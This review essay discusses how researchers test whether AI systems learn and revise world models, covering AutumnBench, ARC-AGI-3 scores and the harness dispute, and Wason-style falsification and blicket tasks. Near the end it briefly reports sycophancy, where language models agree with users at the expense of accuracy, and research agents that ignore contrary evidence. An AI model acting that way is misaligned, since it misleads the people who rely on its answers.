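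Unlike these results, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) is about causes. Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent does well under a large enough set of changes to its environment, and not only when given new goals, it must have learned an approximate causal model of what generates its data. If the agent is optimal, the model is exact. They also recovered causal relationships from an agent's choices in an artificial example.

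Coping with changes to an environment requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in it. Suppose a lamp and a fan come on together whenever the walker enters C. The transition function gives the probability of that outcome, which is all an agent needs to pursue any goal in the corridor as it stands. It doesn't specify whether the lamp sets off the fan or the fan sets off the lamp. If somebody removes the lamp, the agent needs to know which one triggers the other to predict whether the fan will still start. An experimenter who wants evidence of a model that can handle such changes therefore has to change the environment, not just the goals.

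### Betting with a language model

Unlike probing, the method needs no access to an agent's internal activity, so outsiders could use it on a commercial language model. The prompt can contain the goal and the history, and the model can reply with a move. But the experiments by Richens and colleagues and by Lu and colleagues used only small agents that planned with explicit models.

A trial in the corridor would be easy to run. The experimenter could show the language model a long record of moves and results, without stating any probabilities, and then offer it bets. There are eight combinations of room and move. With 100 attempts in each goal, the experimenter can find the switching point for each combination in seven questions by repeatedly halving the range of k, or 56 questions in all. Because replies can vary, each question might need 20 repetitions, which makes 1,120 prompts. An environment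 with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions and would need about 14,000 questions before any repetitions. An ordinary domain such as a kitchen has no agreed list of states, so the experimenter could test only a few chosen transitions.

The record of moves matters because stating the probability as 0.7 in the prompt would turn the bets into a test of arithmetic. Even with a record, a language model could count the successes, write down "70 out of 100" and bet accordingly. It would be making an inference from data, but the result would be a table of frequencies, which can do only a small part of what a world model is for. Goals that combine several transitions would be more informative here too.

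The agent's bets may also reflect habits that have nothing to do with the environment. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a language model moved around small grid worlds. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but its presence still changed the agent's routes. A model might similarly prefer "right" to "left", or whichever bet comes first in the prompt. The experimenter should therefore swap the order of the bets, swap which move stands for which bet, and check that the switching point stays the same.

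If it does, and the estimates match the true probabilities, the language model has the information. A failure is harder to interpret. A model that switches back and forth as k rises may have no usable estimate of the probability, or it may have one and be bad at placing bets. Richens and colleagues accept that their method can miss what an agent knows if the agent plans badly. Asking the language model directly how often the move succeeds can help separate the two explanations. If its answer is accurate but its bets are erratic, it probably has the information and uses it badly, and simpler bets should then produce a clear switch.

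## Can a system learn the rules of an unfamiliar environment by acting in it?

An experimenter who gives a language model a record of moves and results, as in the proposed betting trial, has already done much of the work of modelling the environment. The experimenter has decided that the rooms and moves matter, and has tried every move often enough to show what it does. A description in words leaves the language model even less to work out, because it names the rooms and states the rules.

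If the experimenter puts an agent in the four-room corridor without an explanation, with a different colour on the screen for each room and two unlabelled buttons, the agent has to work out the rules itself. The experimenter can also watch how it investigates. A corridor and a loop behave identically until the agent tries to go left from A or right from D, so an agent that never makes either move can't have ruled out the loop, even if all its later answers are right. Most people in Wason's card experiment failed to look for the observation that could refute the rule. A system can't make that mistake if it is given a written description of the corridor.

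But an agent can also fail for reasons that have little to do with modelling, such as misreading the screen or forgetting what it saw earlier. It can also succeed by accident. Random button presses will eventually reach D, so the score for random play is an essential control.

### Exploring first and questions later

In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) propose WorldTest, a protocol that separates learning about an environment from being tested on it. The experimenter first tells the agent what type of test will follow, but not its details. The agent then explores without a goal or reward. It can reset the environment at any time and decides when to stop exploring.

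For the test, the experimenter makes a second environment by changing something in the first, such as a rule, the available actions or what the agent can see. The agent now receives a goal, and its score depends only on what it does in the changed environment. Warrier and colleagues write this as

τ(M, ξ) = (M′, R, H),

where M is the original environment, ξ the details of the test, M′ the changed environment, R the scoring rule and H the number of steps. The experimenter chooses τ so that acting well in M′ amounts to answering a question about M. In the corridor, for example, the experimenter might blank out the colours and set the goal of stopping in C. An agent that can do this in the dark knows where its moves lead, and it doesn't have to say so in any particular format.

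Like Tolman's latent learning experiment, the protocol lets the agent explore before it receives any reward. The reward comes later because an agent that practises for one goal can memorise a route to it. After free exploration, the experimenter can test the agent's knowledge of parts of the environment that no single goal would involve.

### Three tests in 43 small worlds

AutumnBench is a set of 43 grid worlds for running the protocol. Most are 16 by 16 squares. Some resemble Atari games, while others imitate plant growth or sandcastle building. Seventeen of the worlds involve chance. The agent can press four arrow keys, click on a square or wait. Each world has three tests, 129 in all.

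- In masked-frame prediction, the agent steps through a recording with part of the grid hidden, and picks the hidden part of the last frame from six options.
- In change detection, it plays a version of the world in which one rule changes at some point, and has to name the first frame that shows the change.
- In planning, it has to bring part of the grid into a target arrangement, and can no longer reset.

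Change detection comes closest to testing whether an agent notices that its model has failed. Warrier and colleagues define the change as the first observation that was impossible under the old rules. If someone locks the corridor's door between B and C, nothing has changed by this definition until the walker tries the door. On the slippery floor, a locked door would never count as a change, because a move right from B already fails 30 per cent of the time. Ten failures in a row would make a sensible agent suspicious, since their probability under the old rules is about six in a million, but they would not be impossible. The test therefore covers only observations that contradict a model, and leaves out the improbable ones that gave Popper trouble.

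### Scores close to those of random play

Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online and tested five language models from 2025. They later added Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The table gives the models' scores as percentages. Its last row is an estimate of what an agent without any model could score, based on the study's figures for random play.

| | Change detection | Masked frame | Planning | Overall |
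|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 22.2 | 27.9 | 32.6 | 27.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 9.5 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.3 | 25.6 | 14.0 | 19.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.6 | 25.6 | 20.9 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.7 | 19.5 | 20.9 | 15.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.8 | 44.2 | 55.8 | 39.9 |
| Random play | at least 16 | 17 | 40 | at least 24 |

Guessing among six options scores 17 per cent on the masked-frame task. In planning, an agent that acted at random for up to 1,000 steps reached the target 39.9 per cent of the time, more often than any of the five 2025 models. In change detection, a late answer still earns at least about 0.2 in partial credit. Random play triggers the change within 1,000 steps 80 per cent of the time, so an agent could play randomly for that long, name the last frame and score at least 16 per cent.

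So the 2025 models' scores are barely evidence that they had learned anything about these worlds. The planning comparison is a little unfair to them, because they made far fewer than 1,000 moves. A thousand grids of ordinary size would fill at least 250,000 tokens, and the models' whole histories averaged between 13,000 and 65,000. Opus 4.6, however, picked the right masked frame 44.2 per cent of the time, which is hard to explain by guessing.

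The overall human score of 90.2 per cent is based on the 80th percentile of twenty people's scores on each problem, rather than their average. Warrier and colleagues chose this measure because online participants vary a lot in effort. Masked-frame and planning problems are scored as either 0 or 1, so the 80th percentile is a full mark whenever at least five of the twenty people succeed. If every person had a one-in-three chance of solving each of these problems, the average score would be 33 per cent, but the 80th percentile would be a full mark on about 85 per cent of them.

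Each model had only one attempt at each problem. A fair comparison would give each model twenty attempts and take the same percentile, or use the average for both people and models. The gap between people and the 2025 models is probably real, given how close those models were to random play, but comparing 90.2 with 27.5 overstates it by an unknown amount.

The single attempt also makes each model's score less certain. On a subset of problems, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 26 per cent with the original prompt and 6 per cent after another Claude tool rewrote the prompt to improve it.

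A low score doesn't show that an agent has no model, because the agent may have a good model and use it badly. Warrier and colleagues built an agent that had the exact program of every world, and it still did significantly worse than the human figure on all three tests. For example, it searched no more than ten moves ahead when planning, so it failed when the target was further away.

### Resets, waiting and repeated actions

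People and models explored differently. People reset the world at least once in all 43 environments. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset it in 31 of them, although o3 failed to reset in only three. In Warrier and colleagues' count of the distinct actions each agent tried, resets and waiting each made up about 12.5 per cent for people, but together made up less than 7 per cent for every model.

Resetting lets an agent repeat its actions with one change and see the effect. To look for this, Warrier and colleagues compared the actions just before each reset with those just after it. They found the longest series of actions that occurred in the same order in both stretches, with or without gaps, and divided its length by the length of the stretch. A ratio of 1 means an exact repeat. The average was 0.637 for people and between 0.188 (o3) and 0.360 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) for the models. The researchers suggest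 that people were running controlled experiments, but say that only a study that interferes with resets could establish this.

At least part of the difference has a simpler explanation. The human version of each world ran by itself at three to eight frames a second, and a person who did nothing was recorded as waiting. The models' version stood still until they acted. The comparison of actions around resets includes waits, so if six out of ten actions in each stretch are waits, the ratio is at least 0.6 whatever the other four are. A person who only paused to think would therefore look like a careful experimenter. Recalculating the ratio without waits would show how much of the difference remains. The count of resets doesn't have this problem, because doing nothing doesn't reset a world.

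Poor exploration can explain only some of the models' failures. The program for each world contains conditional rules, such as what happens when the agent clicks on a certain object. People triggered 92.5 per cent of these rules while exploring. Claude 4 Sonnet triggered 82.5 per cent, but still answered only about a quarter of the questions correctly. Models tended to score better in worlds where they had triggered more of the rules, but the correlations were modest (between 0.29 and 0.40).

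### A rule that survived contrary evidence

Warrier and colleagues also report that the models often failed to revise their beliefs, especially in masked-frame prediction. A model would note that the recording contradicted a rule it had learned while exploring, then still answer from the old rule. This conclusion comes from reading the models' notes, and the paper doesn't report how often it happened.

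The only notes printed in full, from Claude 4 Sonnet, show a messier failure. In a world containing a blue square, Claude pressed "right" and the square moved left, so Claude noted that the controls were reversed. It later noted that three of the four arrow keys moved the square left and that clicking did nothing. It doesn't seem to have tried waiting. In the recording, the square moved while nobody was pressing anything, and it also moved up and down, which Claude had never seen.

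This should have cast doubt on the rule about the keys. Chance affects what happens in this world, so the square may have been moving at random all along and matched the key presses only by coincidence. Claude noticed that the movement was new. It proposed gravity, then an oscillation, then a steady upward drift, dropping each when the next frame didn't fit, but it never reconsidered the rule about the keys. Its final answer relied on where somebody had clicked, although it had earlier noted that clicks had no effect.

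So Claude could reject a rule, but it revised its account to fit one frame at a time and didn't look for a single set of rules to cover both the exploration and the recording.

Opus 4.6 still scored only 19.8 per cent in change detection, no better than o3 and not much above the lowest score possible from random play. But Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, and scores on a second interactive benchmark have changed greatly since then.

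### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's earlier puzzles tested whether a system could infer a rule from a few pairs of grids. In March 2026 the foundation released an interactive successor. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 squares. The controls vary by game and can include up to five keys, an undo button and the ability to select a square. The player isn't told what the controls do or how to win. The first level is easy and shows how the game works, and later levels combine its rules in harder ways.

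The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so that players could rely only on basic ideas about objects, space, simple physics and agents with goals. They also tried to make every game new. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs.

This test controls for luck much more carefully than AutumnBench does. For each level, software mapped the states a player could reach, merging different histories that led to the same state, and estimated how often random play would win. The limit was generally one win in 10,000 attempts, although a first level could be easier. In one game, random play wins the first level once in 355 attempts.

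Twenty-five of the games are public. Another 55 are semi-private: the foundation uses them to test models over the internet but doesn't publish them. The last 55 are for a competition. *Schema* (2026), a paper on agents that write programs to reproduce unfamiliar environments, notes that academic researchers generally can't use either private set, so outsiders can't check the main scores.

An agent's score for a level depends on how many actions it needed. If a is that number and h is the human baseline, the score is

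S = (h/a)²,

with a small bonus for beating the baseline. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1 per cent. The foundation stops an agent after five times the baseline. Later levels count for more, and an agent that completes only three levels of a five-level game can't score above 40 per cent for it.

A score depends on both how many levels a system completes and how many actions it takes, so different performances can produce the same score. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in July 2026. Completing every level with about 1.8 times the baseline number of actions would fit that score, as would completing fewer than half the levels with human efficiency.

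*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the score counts only actions in the game, not thinking. An agent with a good model can try out a hundred plans in its head and carry out the best one, as Craik's organism could, while an agent without one has to try them in the game, and each attempt lowers its score. However, the formula also penalises curiosity, since a careful player who tested a rule twice before relying on it would score lower than one who guessed right the first time.

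### What 100 per cent means for people

When the foundation says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, it means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed every level. It excluded games that fell short of this. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it, so people who gave up don't affect it.

momom2, a pseudonymous forum user, called the headline contrast between 100 per cent for people and under 1 per cent for AI "basically p-hacking", because the rules guarantee people a high figure. That is too harsh on the selection of games. A test of machines should leave out games that nobody can solve, as ARC-AGI-2 did with its puzzles. But the objection to the comparison is fair. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's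 own logs that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent. OpenAI had an interest in a lower human figure, but an estimate of this size is what one would expect if many people don't finish a game and half of those who complete a level use more actions than the baseline.

Even so, the models tested at the March release scored far below any plausible human average. In the April version of the paper, which uses revised scoring, Opus 4.6 had the best score at 0.50 per cent, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.40, GPT-5.4 at 0.20 and a test version of Grok 4.20 at 0.10.

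Simpler programs had done better in a preview competition in 2025. The winner was a small network that learned to predict which actions would change anything on the screen, and tried those. It scored 12.58 per cent on three hidden games while representing very little of how a game worked. The games and possibly the scoring were different, so the numbers aren't comparable, but the result suggests that a score of 10 or 15 per cent is not necessarily a sign of modelling.

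### The dispute over the harness

A harness is the software around a model that supplies its prompts, memory and tools during a test. The foundation deliberately kept its official harness minimal. It gave the model the grid and a prompt saying that it was playing a game and should win, and it carried the text of the model's reply over to the next turn.

The foundation had a good reason for this. Designers who know the games can build their understanding into a harness, and the score then reflects that understanding as much as the model's ability. The foundation had hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tried these on other games. On a version of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0 without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0 with or without the harness.

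OpenAI objected in July that the official harness also took away a model's earlier reasoning, which a player needs. OpenAI's models reason privately before they reply, and the harness discarded this reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and brief notes. When the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. OpenAI ran the public games with two settings from its own products. One keeps the private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote only a sixth as much text.

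The foundation replied that official scores leave out settings specific to one provider so that the comparison between models is fair, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. A single minimal harness is the natural choice for ranking models from different companies. But to find out whether a system can learn the rules of a game, an experimenter should let it remember what it has worked out, just as the people in the foundation's test centre remembered their thoughts from one move to the next. The two settings contain no information about any of the games, unlike a harness built around particular ones. OpenAI's result is therefore a case in which the conditions of the test hid a system's competence.

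### One model, two scores

ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning and compacts long conversations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize, gives results from both harnesses on the semi-private games for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much reasoning the model does before it replies.

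| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated the benchmark at 99.9 per cent. Many reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, but Sol's score came from the minimal harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out in correcting its own coverage. The fairer comparison is between 7.8 and 62.7 per cent. That is still a very large improvement in two months, and a change of memory settings cannot explain it.

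TNW also pointed to the bottom row, where Astra scored 96.7 per cent with no reasoning effort. If that setting switches off private reasoning, the harness had none to preserve, so the gain from 35.2 per cent must have come mostly from how it handled the conversation's history. Under the Standard harness, no reasoning also did better than low reasoning, perhaps because a model that can't think privately puts more of its thinking into the notes that the harness keeps. Repeating the test with each setting switched on separately would help settle both questions.

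Astra's score of 62.7 per cent shows that it can often write down enough about an unfamiliar game to continue from its notes. Under this harness, Astra relies on these notes to retain information. ARC Prize describes them as a compact symbolic shorthand. One entry lists the lengths of a game's moving parts, and another gives an order for extending and shortening them. If OpenAI's estimate for human testers is about right, Astra's score is above the average person's.

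The score of 99.9 per cent shows that Astra can learn almost all of these games when it has a working memory. In a run at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Random play and brute-force search can't produce that result, because it requires an agent to work out from few observations what the controls do and what counts as winning.

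ARC Prize also watched Astra play in a third harness, where it could write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, added others for combat and moving patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. This closely fits the definition of reasoning as building, using and rejecting models. However, this is a selected example, and the human testers had no such tools.

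### Practice as a rival explanation

As with ARC-AGI-2, practice is a more plausible rival explanation than recall, although the foundation accepts a small risk that the semi-private games will leak. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that practice had already inflated scores on the two earlier benchmarks. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning. These are the colours ARC puzzles use, but the prompt did not mention ARC or its colours.

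For this reason, the foundation made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them largely different rules. This limits what a developer can gain by training a model on copies of the public games, but general expectations about games would still carry over. A system could learn from thousands of generated games that one key usually moves a character, that a first level teaches the basic rule, and that matching shapes often belong together. People bring similar expectations from video games, so it would be odd to disqualify a machine for having them, but they make the games less unfamiliar than they look.

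Other companies' models soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results*, with entries up to 20 November 2026, lists Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46 per cent, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and GPT-6.2 at 100. The list doesn't give the harness for each score, but these are probably Provider Adapter results, because its figure for Astra is 99.95 per cent.

Some recent models do badly on interactive tests. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 81.7 per cent on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55 per cent on the interactive ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 had a similar gap in July, scoring 92.5 and 7.78 per cent. A system can therefore infer rules well from examples chosen for it and still do badly when it has to find the examples itself. Memory settings explain part of the gap for GPT-5.6 and may explain part of it for Inkling.

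Perception may also explain some of it. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception matters more than planning in these games, where a model receives the picture as a large table of numbers. The foundation disagrees, citing the game that Opus 4.6 could play only with the Duke harness, which used the same numerical format. But that harness let the model run programs on the grids, so the model may have used programs in place of its own perception.

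ARC Prize describes its games as deterministic and closed-ended, so a single failed prediction refutes a rule, and an agent never has to decide whether repeated failures are just bad luck. The rules also stay the same throughout a game, although later levels add to them. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 therefore don't show what Astra would do if a key that had worked for five levels stopped working in the sixth. AutumnBench's change detection was designed for that situation, and testing the late-2026 models on it would complement their ARC-AGI-3 scores well.

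## Does the system abandon a model that the evidence contradicts?

A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is weak evidence that a system gives up false models, because it may have guessed the rules correctly at the first attempt. A better test is a problem that has a tempting wrong answer and gives the system a way to discover the error.

### Two, four, six

Peter Wason, who devised the four-card task, had built such a problem a few years earlier. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960), he told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They wrote down other triples, with their reasons for choosing them, and he told them whether each one fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. If they were wrong, he told them so and they carried on.

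The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Most students first announced something narrower, such as "numbers that rise by two". Six got it right at their first announcement, 22 got it wrong, and one never announced a rule. Fifteen of those 22 had not tried any triple that conflicted with the reasons they had written down. The six who got it right tried an average of 1.79 conflicting triples for every one that agreed with their reasons, compared with 0.24 for the 22 who got it wrong.

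Suppose a student gives "rises by two" a probability of 0.8 and "any increasing numbers" a probability of 0.2. The table shows the answer each rule predicts for three possible tests.

| Triple | If the rule is "rises by two" | If the rule is "any increasing numbers" |
|---|---|---|
| 8-10-12 | Yes | Yes |
| 6-4-2 | No | No |
| 1-2-3 | No | Yes |

Ten triples like 8-10-12 will get ten yeses and leave the probabilities at 0.8 and 0.2. The student may feel surer after each one, but has learned nothing about which rule is right. Asking about 6-4-2, where the student expects a "no", doesn't help either. Of these triples, only 1-2-3 distinguishes the rules, and a "yes" refutes "rises by two".

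If the answers are wrong 10 per cent of the time, a single "yes" to 1-2-3 is less decisive. The second rule's probability rises to 0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 0.69. The student should favour it but still give the old rule nearly one chance in three. Another "yes" to a triple of the same kind raises the figure to about 0.95, provided the errors are independent. So a system that waits for a second observation before it gives up a model may be weighing the evidence correctly.

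After Wason's students heard that their rule was wrong, the first triple they tried still fitted it in more than half of cases. One student announced that the middle number was the mean of the other two, and next announced the same rule in different words, that the third number was the second plus the difference between the first two.

### When looking for a "yes" makes sense

Many psychologists took Wason's result as evidence of a general confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, thought his students were following a sensible strategy that didn't suit the task. People tend to test cases in which they expect a "yes", a strategy the paper calls positive testing. It fails in Wason's task because every triple that rises by two also increases, so testing such triples can't show that "rises by two" is too narrow a rule.

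If the hidden rule had been "consecutive even numbers", the guess "rises by two" would have been too broad instead of too narrow. Only positive tests such as 1-3-5 could then refute it, because any triple that doesn't rise by two would get the expected "no".

Positive tests are also better when the predicted property is rare and the hypothesis picks out about the right number of cases. Suppose a disease affects 1 per cent of people, and a doctor's hypothesis also picks out 1 per cent, half of them wrongly. Examining somebody predicted to be ill has an even chance of refuting the hypothesis. Examining somebody predicted to be well has about one chance in 200, because the missed patients are scattered among the 99 per cent predicted to be well. In general, if a proportion t of cases have the property and the hypothesis picks out the same proportion, a positive test is (1 − t)/t times as likely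 to refute it as a negative test.

Klayman and Ha distinguish testing cases where one expects a "no" from testing cases where one's hypothesis is most likely to fail. Popper recommended only the second. Counting the tests where a system expects a "no" measures how often it follows Popper's advice only if the hidden rule is broader than the system's guess.

A better measure is the expected reduction in uncertainty. *BoxingGym* (2025), a set of simulated environments for testing automated scientists, makes this possible by giving each environment a known probability distribution over its hidden quantities, θ, and over the outcome, y, of any experiment, d. The expected information from an experiment is then

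H(θ) − E[H(θ | y, d)],

where H measures uncertainty in bits and E is the average over possible outcomes. For the student above, 8-10-12 is worth nothing and 1-2-3 is worth 0.72 bits, or 0.36 if one answer in ten is wrong. BoxingGym also scores a system's predictions separately, along with how much its explanation helps a novice to predict.

### Language models play Wason's game

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a version of the number game to eight language models, three of them with reasoning both on and off. In each of 80 games, the starting triple fitted the hidden rule and three other plausible rules. The model stated its current guess, tested a triple and received an answer, up to 45 times. In some runs, the prompt also included an instruction to take a property of the model's last triple and try the opposite.

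The table shows the percentage of rules found and, as in Wason's study, the ratio of tests that conflicted with the current guess to tests that agreed with it.

| System | Rules found | Conflicting tests per agreeing test | Rules found with the "opposites" prompt | Conflicting tests per agreeing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11 | 0.25 | 16 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 33 | 0.50 | 36 | 0.63 |
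| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 41 | 0.14 | 61 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73 | 0.66 | 78 | 0.75 |

All the models preferred tests that agreed with their guesses, and those with a weaker preference tended to find more rules. With the prompt, the same model chose different tests and had a different success rate, which is some evidence that the tests themselves matter. The prompt also made several models write more, which might have helped by itself, though QwQ-32B improved while writing less.

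Switching reasoning on raised the success rate of all three sizes of Qwen3 even though it made their tests more one-sided, so the choice of tests can't fully explain success. Reasoning must have improved something else, perhaps how the models used the answers they received.

The scoring is also generous, because a model succeeded if any of its guesses was right. A system that ignored the answers and worked through a list of likely rules could have done well. Jhaveri and colleagues report checking that success reflected real exploration, but scoring only the final guess would be a simpler safeguard and would also detect a system that named the right rule and then dropped it.

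Language models have probably read about the 2-4-6 task, so *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaces the numbers with words. A player might see "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", which suggest the rule is "vertebrates" when it is actually "animals". To discover that the rule is broader, the player has to try an invertebrate, such as a lobster. Each of twelve models played 100 games of up to 20 turns.

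GPT-5.2-Chat won 75 per cent of its games, and only 27 per cent of its tests were positive. Among models without extended reasoning, the best won 41 per cent of its games, and between 66 and 82 per cent of their tests were positive. GPT-5-Nano, a small reasoning model, won only 12 per cent. A second copy of each model acted as referee, and its occasional wrong answers had little effect on the outcomes of the games.

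In every game, however, the rule was broader than the examples suggested, and the 100 games used only five rules. A wrong guess lost the player only one turn, so a player could skip the tests and guess "vertebrates", then "animals", moving to a wider category each time. Adding games whose rules are narrower than they look would defeat this heuristic and show whether a system adapts its tests to the problem, as Klayman and Ha recommend.

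### Machines that light up

Developmental psychologists study similar abilities with a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022) counts eleven possible arrangements for three objects, A, B and C. In seven, one blicket is enough to light the machine (a disjunctive rule), and in the other four, at least two blickets are needed (a conjunctive rule).

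Putting all three objects on the machine lights it in all eleven arrangements, so that test is as useless as 8-10-12. Putting A on alone lights it in four, so the learner can rule out seven arrangements if the machine lights and four if it doesn't. No strategy can always identify the arrangement in three tests, because three yes-or-no answers can distinguish only eight cases.

The task also allows the learner to reject a whole class of rules. If the machine stays dark with A, B or C alone but lights up with all three, that result refutes every disjunctive arrangement, and the learner has to give up an assumption about what kind of rule to look for. The coin program could not give up such an assumption, because it held only three fixed biases.

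GX-Chen and colleagues found in *How Can We Help Them Think Like Scientists?* (2025) that language models reliably inferred disjunctive rules but systematically struggled with conjunctive ones. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), human adults share this bias, whereas young children explore with fewer preconceptions. The bias is therefore a poor reason to deny that language models have causal models.

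Jhaveri and colleagues ran 192 blicket games with four or eight objects and three kinds of rule. To succeed, a model had to name all the blickets and the rule. With the ordinary prompt, success rates ranged from 11 per cent for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 80 per cent for QwQ-32B. The "opposites" prompt raised the success rate of Qwen3-32B with reasoning from 57 to 86 per cent.

They also trained Qwen3 models to imitate the tests the same models had chosen in the number game under that prompt. The trained models then did better with blickets without being told to think in opposites. This is encouraging for building better automated scientists, but it makes testing them harder, because a large number of conflicting tests may reflect only a trained habit of trying the opposite. The experimenter also has to check what the system does with the answers.

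### Altered laws of physics

NewtonBench, by Tianshi Zheng and colleagues, is a counterfactual variant of this kind of test. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes it as 324 tasks in twelve areas of physics, each with a systematically altered law. For example, a force might fall with the cube of the distance instead of the square. The system chooses the inputs, sees the result and has to state the law. A system that starts from the textbook law, which holds in the real world but not in the task, has to abandon it.

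*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) scores these tasks by whether the system's formula has the same form as the hidden law, ignoring the values of constants, and by the formula's errors on 5,000 new inputs. The two scores can conflict because a formula of the wrong form may fit closely over a narrow range, and one of the right form with a bad constant will predict badly.

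Other studies have found similar gaps between abilities. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), systems looked for altered versions of published laws, such as a law of earthquake shaking with an extra term for distance. They did not consistently choose the best of the laws they had produced, so they sometimes kept a worse model than one they had already built. In *EurekaBench* (2026), the strongest agents came close to human scientists in predictive accuracy but scored much lower on whether their proposed mechanisms led to scientific insights.

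An experimenter can separate these abilities by giving the system a record of tests that someone else chose. If the system finds the rule from that record but not from tests it chooses itself, its weakness is in exploring. If it also fails with a good record, the experimenter can then ask it for a prediction after each observation to see whether it gives up a refuted rule.

*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) tests a system in simulated rooms, one of which follows ordinary physics while others each change a single law. The system therefore also has to recognise when ordinary physics holds. If every room had an altered law, a system that always reported a new law would appear to do well.

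### Evidence that leaves the answer unchanged

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) examined more than 25,000 runs of research agents in eight domains. In 68 per cent of runs the agents ignored evidence, and in 26 per cent they revised a belief because it had been refuted. The 68 per cent figure is more worrying. The 26 per cent figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the agents' beliefs were refuted. Both figures also depend on what the agents wrote down.

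*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) changes the data and compares the agents' answers, rather than relying on the agents' own account. The researchers first made harmless changes to biological analysis tasks, such as shuffling and renaming the cells and genes. The agents gave the same answer 98 per cent of the time, about as often as when they repeated the unchanged task. Next, the researchers removed the evidence for the right answer. The agents noticed the loss, but those built on Claude still received 77 per cent of the credit for giving the original answer. Even when the researchers reversed the evidence, the answer often stayed the same.

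Because the harmless changes had so little effect, the experiment is good evidence that many answers didn't come from the data. They may have come from what the model already knew about biology, and keeping such an answer can be reasonable. Suppose established research makes a claim 99 per cent likely, and the new data are nine times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true. The claim is still about 92 per cent likely. An invented domain avoids this difficulty because the system has no established research to weigh against the observations.

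### Imitated revision

A system can also appear to revise its model without doing so. A text predictor can learn to produce phrases such as "I was wrong", so they are evidence of revision only if the system's later predictions change accordingly. In AutumnBench, for example, Claude 4 Sonnet's notes show it dropping one explanation after another without reconsidering the rule that had caused the problem.

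Phrases can also make disagreement look like agreement. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) looked at how language models respond to false statements in five languages, and found that they often expressed disagreement in affirmative or indirect wording. A marker who searched for words of agreement could mistake a correction for acceptance of the false statement.

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) makes an agent attach a probability to each hypothesis and link every change to a piece of evidence. The agent's initial probabilities barely distinguished the hypotheses it later supported from those it later rejected, but its final ones separated them clearly. We would expect this if the agent followed the evidence, but the agent itself interpreted the evidence and assigned the probabilities. The record makes the agent's reasoning easier to check, but someone still has to check it against predictions.

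A more serious confound is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. When a user says "That's wrong" and the model changes its answer, it may have found a mistake or may only be agreeing with the user. In the test of mathematical self-correction by Jhaveri and colleagues, for example, a model was told that its answer was wrong only when it was. A retrained Qwen3-8B eventually solved 60 per cent of the problems in one set, compared with 33 per cent for the original. Finding the right answer took some ability, but the test can't show whether either model would have kept a right answer after being told it was wrong.

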